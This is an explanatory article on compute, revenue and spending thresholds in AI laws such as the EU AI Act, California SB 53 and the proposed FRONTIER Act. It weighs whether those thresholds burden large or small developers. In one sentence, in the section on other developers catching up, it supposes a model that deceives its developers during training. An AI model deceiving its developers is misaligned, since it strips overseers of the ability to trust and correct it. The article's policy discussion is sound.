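# Size thresholds in AI regulation and whether large companies escape or bear the burden

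## What size thresholds are and what they measure

A size threshold is a number in a law at which duties begin or increase. Such thresholds predate AI regulation. In the United States, for example, a private employer must offer family and medical leave only if it has at least 50 workers. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several American states have set size thresholds for companies that develop AI. Much of the argument about those rules is over how high the thresholds are, what they count, and which companies exceed them.

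The rules deal mainly with large general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer "trains" a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Legislators worry about both the risk and the power that result. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it. The American laws on the most advanced models define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Power is a concern because few companies can afford to build these models, and those few may dominate markets or outlast any regulator. A threshold is a proxy for one of these concerns, and it may track risk, power or neither. Supporters hold that thresholds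 rightly put the burden on the largest developers. Some critics think the burden ends up on smaller firms, and others think the largest firms escape it anyway.

### Why a law would use a number at all

A numerical threshold lets regulators identify which models a rule covers without testing them all. If a law instead required safety tests for every "dangerous" model, somebody would have to test every model to find out which ones it covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, makes the case for measuring the computing work used in training. Every model requires it, developers can estimate it before training begins, and regulators can verify it afterwards. The largest training runs also cost so much that a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers. The article recommends using the threshold only as a first filter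 to trigger closer scrutiny, along with a way of updating the number.

Thresholds on company size are justified differently, by companies' capacity to pay. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the pending federal FRONTIER Act, made this argument in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying that tying coverage to large research and development budgets keeps uniform mandates off startups.

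### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Total FLOP is like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second is like its speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which would turn a limit on total work into a limit on speed.

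Multiplying four numbers gives the total operations used in training. Suppose a company uses 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (about that of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, at the precision typical for this work). Suppose also that the chips average 40% of their peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and that training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

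25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP

That run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but falls short of the American threshold of 10^26. It would pass the American threshold if it ran for sixteen more days, or if better engineering raised utilisation to 50% of peak speed, at which the same chips would perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations in the same 100 days. The developer knows the true utilisation rate from its logs, but an outsider who guesses the wrong rate can misjudge whether the run passes the American threshold.

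The laws also count more compute than most published estimates do. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, which is shorter, later training on more specialised material. The EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like its counterparts in California and New York, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications to the original run. If the company in the example used a further 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total would be about 1.06 × 10^26, which would put the model above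 the American threshold under the statutory count but not under a conventional estimate.

Another problem is that a second company can take a finished model and train it further. Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, the result counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Otherwise it counted as a derivative of the original.

None of these counts includes the computing a model uses to answer people's questions after release, which for a popular model can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. Two models with the same training compute therefore fall on the same side of a compute threshold, even if one has a hundred million users and the other has never been released.

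### Revenue, spending, market value and users

Revenue is the most common measure of the company itself. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $500 million a year and include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Without that rule, a large company could stay under the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with almost no sales. The rule also means that a small laboratory crosses the threshold as soon as a large group buys control of it. Revenue from any business counts, including a retailer's grocery sales. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but has no product yet has almost none.

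A spending threshold covers that laboratory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines revenue with "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months, which include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Oddly, money a company spends on testing its models for danger moves it closer to the threshold. SB 1047 used a narrower measure, the cost of computing for a single model, and set the threshold at $100 million.

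No AI law in force sets a threshold by market value, the price investors put on a whole company. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, accepts an average market value of €75 billion as an alternative to €7.5 billion in annual European revenue. Because share prices include expected future profits, market value can reflect a company's power before its sales do. But it changes daily, and for a private company it depends on the price investors agreed at the last funding round.

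The number of users measures reach, or roughly how many people a single failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers play a smaller role in the AI Act. The number of business customers is one of the criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, weighs when deciding whether to place a model in the upper tier.

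### How the lines work

Training compute describes a model, while the other measures mostly describe a company. The American state laws combine the two. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it also passes the revenue test. A startup with $50 million in sales that trains such a model is a frontier developer but not a large one. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only rents other companies' models is neither.

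SB 1047 had essentially one threshold, and nearly all its duties applied above it. This design gives companies a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, and it treats nearly identical firms on either side very differently. Using several tiers makes each increase in duties smaller, though each threshold then has to be justified. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that both laws require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report but impose other duties only on large ones. The EU also uses tiers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes how Commission guidelines use 10^23 operations as the sign that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 as the mark of the upper tier, "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

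Thresholds also differ in how strictly they apply. In the American laws, a model's classification depends only on whether it is above 10^26. The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the company proves otherwise. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must provide the evidence. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper tier directly.

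Even a fixed threshold can change if officials have the authority to change it. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature, and New York's regulators can write their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Seven laws, bills and orders supply most of the numbers in the debate.

| Law, bill or order | Threshold | Measure | Status and date |
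|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Training compute | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (presumption) | Training compute | In force; adopted June 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Training compute, spending | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; upper tier above $500 million a year | Training compute, revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
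| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Training compute, revenue | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Training compute, revenue | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; higher tiers at $50 million revenue plus $1 billion AI spending, and at $5 billion plus $10 billion, over 36 months | Training compute, revenue, spending | Bill; introduced July 2026 |

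DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the starting date for California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the one for Illinois. The federal bill went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth in training compute at the recent pace. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. As compute grows, a fixed threshold also covers more developers each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, and that analysts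 expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts hold and nobody raises the threshold, rules that legislators aimed at a few giants could become an ordinary condition of doing business in the field.

### What it means to escape, and who pays

People who complain that the largest firms escape can mean different things. The simplest is that the law does not cover those firms. A trillion-dollar company has no obligations under a threshold of 10^26 training operations if it only buys access to other developers' models, or if it keeps its own training runs at 9 × 10^25.

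A law can also cover a firm but require little of it. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while the modest ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. For example, Gluck notes that a developer can meet the transparency duty in the "system card", a technical description that companies commonly publish with a new model anyway, and that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular safety test.

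Finally, a firm may have substantial legal obligations, break the rules and go unpunished because the regulator lacks staff, prosecutors fear the consequences of crippling a very large company, or the fine is too small to notice. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 0.002% for one that brings in $50 billion.

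These complaints call for different remedies. Lowering a threshold helps only when the law does not already cover the company in question. If the duties or their enforcement are weak, lowering the threshold changes nothing for the largest companies and requires smaller ones to comply too.

That list shows whom the law binds, but those companies may not bear the cost in the end. Economists make the same distinction for taxes, since buyers can end up paying a tax levied on sellers. New York's law specifies who pays some of the cost by charging large frontier developers proportional shares of the state's expenses for running part of its programme. Whether companies pass their costs on to customers depends on the kind of cost. An annual audit or a written safety plan costs about the same however many customers a company has. In standard price theory, such a cost gives the company no reason to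 change its prices in the short run, so its owners bear it. A cost that rises with each customer, such as extra checks on every account, pushes prices up.

Fixed costs instead discourage firms from entering the market if they could not earn the money back. The weaker competition hurts customers, and the established developers may come out ahead even though they have the legal duties. Companies far below any threshold can also bear some of the burden. A startup that builds its product on a large developer's model may find new restrictions in its contract, or wait longer for the next version, even though the law doesn't cover it.

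## The view that thresholds rightly put the burden on the largest developers

Supporters of size thresholds think the burden belongs on a few large companies. They argue that the most serious dangers appear first in the most capable models, which only a few rich companies make, and that those companies can afford the duties. They add that a developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, so it is clear in advance whom the law covers. Supporters disagree about whether training compute should determine who has duties or only trigger a closer look, and about whether a law should single out models or companies.

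### Danger, means and certainty

The premise about danger depends on how unpredictable large models are. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could barely do arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, and the ability to help build a weapon might appear just as abruptly. The company with the largest model would encounter it first. Partly for this reason, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Biden administration set the threshold in its 2023 executive order above every model that existed at the time. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass that threshold (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

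*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator has few firms and few training runs to monitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats spending on that scale as a sign that a developer can also pay to comply.

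Lawyers call the principle behind this view proportionality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, defines regulation as proportionate when the duties match the risk and the organisation has the resources to carry them out without a loss of innovation. Its examples include banking, where American law singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets for extra scrutiny. California's legislators applied the resources test when they added a revenue threshold to the bill that became SB 53, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They first set the threshold at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, also argues that rules on developers put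 less growth at risk, because most of the gain from AI will probably come from using it rather than building it.

The two tests can give different answers. SB 53 requires much less of a company with $50 million in sales than of one with $5 billion, even if they train equally large models and so, on this reasoning, pose the same danger. A supporter who cares mainly about danger has reason to object to this distinction based on ability to pay.

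The main advantage of training compute over direct tests for dangerous abilities is certainty. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so outsiders have records to check. Developers can budget compute in advance, but they get test results only after they have paid for the training. Evaluators also have no standard method and can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when a company can first know its status the "determination time", and observe that a law can hardly govern how a company handles training data if the company learns only after release that the law applies. SB 53's review process reflects the same concern. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. The libertarian Reason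 Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's two thresholds with giving the law a clear scope, at least for now.

Thresholds give developers less certainty than they seem to, because experts disagree about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sides with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on leaving out openly available resources, and with the European Commission on including the larger "teacher" model that a developer uses for distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). It also warns that leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches of training would let developers hide much of their work. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, argue that compute use usually differs by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side of a threshold they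 are on. That is true of a developer at 10^24 operations, but it is much less help to one at 9 × 10^25, where the counting rules decide whether the developer is covered.

### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as an easy way to pick out a small group of models, which their developers then test for dangerous abilities. The test results determine the safeguards. Because the threshold only triggers testing, it can be rough, and it can sit below the level at which danger seems likely. The article estimates that improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A tenfold gain would bring a model trained with 10^25 operations to the level of one trained with 10^26, so if legislators worry about 10^26 models, a cautious threshold would be 10^25.

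Bommasani and colleagues are more reluctant, concluding that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter and should not be the only criterion, since it leaves out how widely people use a model. More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Some wanted a firmer dismissal of compute thresholds and others called them necessary, but all who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly calls the thresholds a useful pre-screen that is not enough to govern a model once training ends.

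The laws in force follow this advice unevenly. The EU's presumption works as a filter because developers can rebut it, while California's 10^26 threshold applies regardless of how a model performs in tests. A defender of SB 53 can reply that its duties are themselves the closer look, because they mostly require companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. That reply is fair while the duties stay that light, but a rough number is a much weaker basis for heavy duties, such as having to get a licence before training a model.

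### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also want rules to bind only the leading developers, but they think a count of operations is the wrong way to identify them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) begins with OpenAI's release of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

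It is also getting harder to decide which models a compute threshold covers. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to design a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a successor with far less compute. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor counts as a frontier model, and different states could decide differently.

Their deeper objection is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded training method. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that oversees them. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. So could a strong model that knows nothing about biological weapons, paired with a weaker one that does.

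Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject the common alternative of regulating uses of AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, credit or services. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have required an assessment from an employer that advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Such rules reach far more businesses than rules for developers do, and they come too late for dangers that arise during training, which users have little ability to detect.

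The two authors prefer the way American law regulates banks and insurers, which is to supervise the company. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. The authors' sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that legislators could count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act also uses a spending test.

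Under such a rule nobody needs to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found and how it had looked for them. If the duty began only when a company found something dangerous, the company would have a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how heavy the duties should be. They describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

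A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, few enough that a contrived reorganisation would stand out.

Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because they think the special challenges come from the models themselves and not from their makers, who vary considerably. Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic measures of company size, because a small developer can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold on AI spending would rightly exempt the large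 company that is only experimenting, but it would still miss a developer like DeepSeek, since a laboratory that reaches the frontier for $300 million a year would fall below the threshold and have no duties.

The two camps disagree less in practice than in theory. Ball and Ramakrishnan call it a sensible intermediate step to use a model's compute to determine which companies a law covers, and then impose duties on the whole company. SB 53 does roughly this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk across their work. Ball opposed SB 1047 but has told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he supports SB 53.

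Two of the people behind these proposals have since joined companies that the thresholds cover. Ball became head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI in July 2026, on a team whose work includes proposals for legislation, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, became Anthropic's global affairs chief in August 2026, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Both wrote before taking these jobs, and neither proposal spares the new employer. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover OpenAI, and the California report warned that a threshold based on employee count could miss Anthropic. Still, Ball's paper leaves open how heavy the duties should be, and a company in OpenAI's position has the most at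 stake in that decision.

### When other developers catch up

The premise about danger is a good reason to watch the leading developer, but this view is weakest in concluding that no one else needs watching. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and many more companies could afford it. Any of them could then train a model with the ability that worried legislators while staying well under the American threshold.

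Some dangers may never have come from the largest models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this would not have covered a chemistry program like MegaSyn. California's definition has no lower threshold for specialised models.

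Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone behind the frontier. They think rules for the leading developers would still be necessary, because new kinds of danger, such as a model that deceives its developers during training, would continue to appear at the frontier first. They also want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

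Supporters can also say that watching the leading company gives early warning. If regulators learn of a dangerous ability when the first company reaches it, others have perhaps two years to prepare defences before it becomes cheap. This seems right to me, but the warning's value depends on what governments do with it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, argues that containing a dangerous ability after it spreads may be prohibitively difficult, since governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. Not training the model would be far easier. A disclosure law such as SB 53 can provide warning of the danger, but it does not stop anyone from training the model.

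### Updating the number

The usual reply is that officials can change the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect any fixed threshold to fail by default. It may cover large models that experience has shown to be harmless, miss small ones that have become dangerous, or do both.

In the 1990s, for example, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes several years in which the controls were ineffective at best.

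Companies fear sudden changes, and legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law about catastrophes to cover everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo would address both concerns with reviews by a competent agency on fixed dates and a clause that limits updates to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field. An early draft of SB 1047 would have expanded automatically as algorithms improved, because it covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model did in 2024. Legislators replaced that clause with the $100 million cost test, which narrows the law as computing gets cheaper.

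The European Commission has been slow to use its power to change the EU's threshold, which it can do by itself through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25. In California, a draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

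Updating the threshold cannot fix both kinds of error, because they call for opposite changes. Raising it spares companies whose models have become ordinary, while catching cheap but dangerous models would require lowering it, and the law would then no longer bind only a few rich companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* already counted more than 200 models above 10^23 operations. Arnold and Bernardo therefore want to pair compute with tests of what models can do, and Maldonado wants a federal body to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep revising it. Either approach would follow the danger more closely, but a developer near the boundary might learn whether the law covers its model only after paying to train it.

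## The view that the rules weigh most on smaller firms

Some critics doubt that a size threshold can exempt small companies from a law for long. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the most detailed case, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has made the most prominent one. They argue that ordinary startups will pass any fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, and that large companies can absorb legal costs more easily. Andreessen Horowitz adds that nobody can cleanly count the cost or compute of a model built on other models. Sacks concludes that established companies support such rules because the rules hold back competitors.

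Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks both have interests in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when young companies become large ones. The firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* is a discussion of thresholds between Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Guido Appenzeller, an investor there who mentions that he sits in on startups' board meetings. Sacks co-founded another venture firm, Craft Ventures. He left his White House post for a role on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

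### Cheaper computing

Appenzeller calls any number in a law "a time bomb". He says leading AI chips went from about 4 trillion to 4 quadrillion operations per second in ten years, and that a hobbyist will eventually be able to train a covered model at home. A chip running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second would need about 790 years to perform 10^25 operations. If chips became a thousand times faster over the next decade, one chip could do it in about ten months, and could reach 10^26 in about eight years. But some of the past gain came from reducing the precision of the arithmetic, which can't continue indefinitely, so hobbyists will probably have to wait longer than that.

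A well-funded startup could pass the EU's threshold today and come close to the American one. At the same speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed runs. Appenzeller says a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million.

A fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of the campaign group Pause AI, which in 2023 proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two years later most commercial models were larger than that, and some open ones had up to 670 billion. The 10^26 threshold has held up much better so far, but the number of models above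 it is forecast to rise, which suggests that it too will become outdated.

Perault doubts that lawmakers could raise the threshold fast enough to keep pace, and the European Commission's slowness over its own threshold supports him. But he would object even to a threshold that officials updated perfectly, because he wants startups to be able to compete at the frontier. This is the main disagreement with people who worry about danger, who think a seven-person company with one of the world's most capable models needs watching as much as Google does. Andreessen Horowitz thinks the law should protect that company because it might be the next Google.

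### Models built on other models

Many startups don't train a large model from scratch. They take an open model, which anybody can download, and fine-tune it by training it further for a purpose such as legal work. Appenzeller and Perault question how to count the cost of such a model. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another company spent $40 million developing, a regulator could attribute either $10 million or $50 million to the first company. The startup may not be able to find out the larger figure, because the original developer doesn't have to publish its spending and may itself have started from someone else's model.

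Appenzeller and Perault's most extreme example is a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's open model Llama on about a million worked solutions from one of DeepSeek's own models. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the related research at both companies. They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. On that estimate, a startup whose final run cost $10 million could reach a $100 million threshold if the law counted all development costs.

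Legislators can avoid much of this problem by counting fewer costs, as SB 1047 did with its separate threshold for fine-tuning. A startup under that rule needs to know only what it spent itself. However, a narrow count also treats a distilled model as a $1,000 project even if it has much of a larger model's ability. Appenzeller and Perault have shown that cost is a poor measure, but some of its errors favour small developers.

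### Legal costs and the charge of regulatory capture

Appenzeller describes startups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Writing an impact report would slow such a company substantially, he says, while Meta or Google can "hire an army of lawyers". A startup might stay out of regulated markets instead. The argument depends on compliance being mostly a fixed cost. An assessment that costs $1 million would take 2% of a $50 million budget and 0.01% of a $10 billion one. The logic is sound, but Appenzeller and Perault's essay gives no figures for compliance costs, so the size of the effect still has to be measured.

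Sacks goes further and accuses established firms of wanting the burden. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he said that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for state rules that hurt startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to its advantage. In July 2026 he applied the charge to open models. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would deter American companies from using them. He cited the coding startup Cursor and Thinking Machines, which both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Such labelling would burden startups even without a size threshold.

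Large developers have supported some of these laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it praised the exemptions for startups. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits, while Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying network opposed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

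Transformer takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies expect compliance to be easy. That fits Sacks's theory if compliance is easy only for rich companies, but it also fits a law that requires little of any company. The exemptions weaken the theory, because a company that wanted to burden startups would have little reason to praise a law that exempts them. The theory is more plausible for mid-sized rivals, which would have to follow the same rules with less money.

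Sacks also wrote that testing requirements would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a city that loses fifty restaurants still has plenty of competition, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model and losing one or two would matter.

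### Thresholds based on revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer to base thresholds on revenue. A company earns significant revenue only once people use its product, so the law would not apply to researchers until then. By that point, they argue, the company can pay for lawyers and auditors. Regulators also would not have to divide the cost of a model among everyone who contributed to it.

The level of the threshold matters a great deal. They reject a Colorado proposal to exempt developers with up to $5 million in revenue, because the law would still cover many startups. They suggest considering the $100 billion threshold proposed by a Texas legislator, or the $550 billion threshold in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill. When they wrote in May 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revenue anywhere near $100 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in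 about $350 billion in 2024. The competition bill could cover companies like Alphabet because they could also qualify by market value, but a $550 billion threshold based on revenue alone would have exempted nearly every leading AI developer.

Some proponents of this view consider California's $500 million revenue threshold too low. They cite a company with few employees that reached annualized sales of $500 million after about 15 months, and say that SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google and Microsoft. The law would do so only if the company had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which startups that build on other developers' models usually have not done. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, given the billions of dollars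 that a competitive model now requires.

A revenue test also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence. Such a laboratory could train a dangerous model, or have one stolen, before the law applied to it. Appenzeller and Perault's proposal is a reasonable way to identify who can pay for compliance, but it gives almost no information about whose model is dangerous.

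### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These arguments intensified in autumn 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require independent evaluators to examine frontier models, let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and preempt some state laws.

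Sacks responded the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced in part. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He expected the threshold to raise costs for smaller firms and independent developers and to benefit richer laboratories.

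A hundredfold gap is about three years of growth in training compute at the recent pace, so 10^25 operations is roughly what the leading developers used in 2023. Algorithms have also improved. If their efficiency doubles every nine months, 10^25 operations now accomplish about what 1.6 × 10^26 did three years ago, which is above the threshold in the state laws. Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier, but whether this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover the leading companies, its threshold should rise as they use more compute. If it is meant to address dangerous abilities, it has no reason to exempt a model because others have become better.

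The objection about startups depends more on whether the bill also has a company-size test. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, under which a developer must meet two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

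Under that test, a startup that spent $14 million of its investors' money on a 10^25 run would have no duties, and neither would an independent developer. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language. This is good evidence that the draft has the same test, but the drafters might have changed the details, for example by following the state laws and placing basic duties on every company above the compute threshold. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor EconoTimes mentions a company-size test in reporting Sacks's objections.

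If the draft has the test, most of the objection about startups fails. Compared with a 10^26 threshold, a 10^25 threshold would add only companies that already have large AI revenue or budgets and train smaller models. Some of these are Anthropic's competitors, so Sacks could still argue that the bill favours the leaders. He could also point to the word "eventually" in his post. As training gets cheaper and more software includes AI, many large technology companies might earn $500 million from AI and train a 10^25 model, though they would still be far from most of Silicon Valley. If the draft lacks the test, he is largely right, and the startups Appenzeller describes could be covered now.

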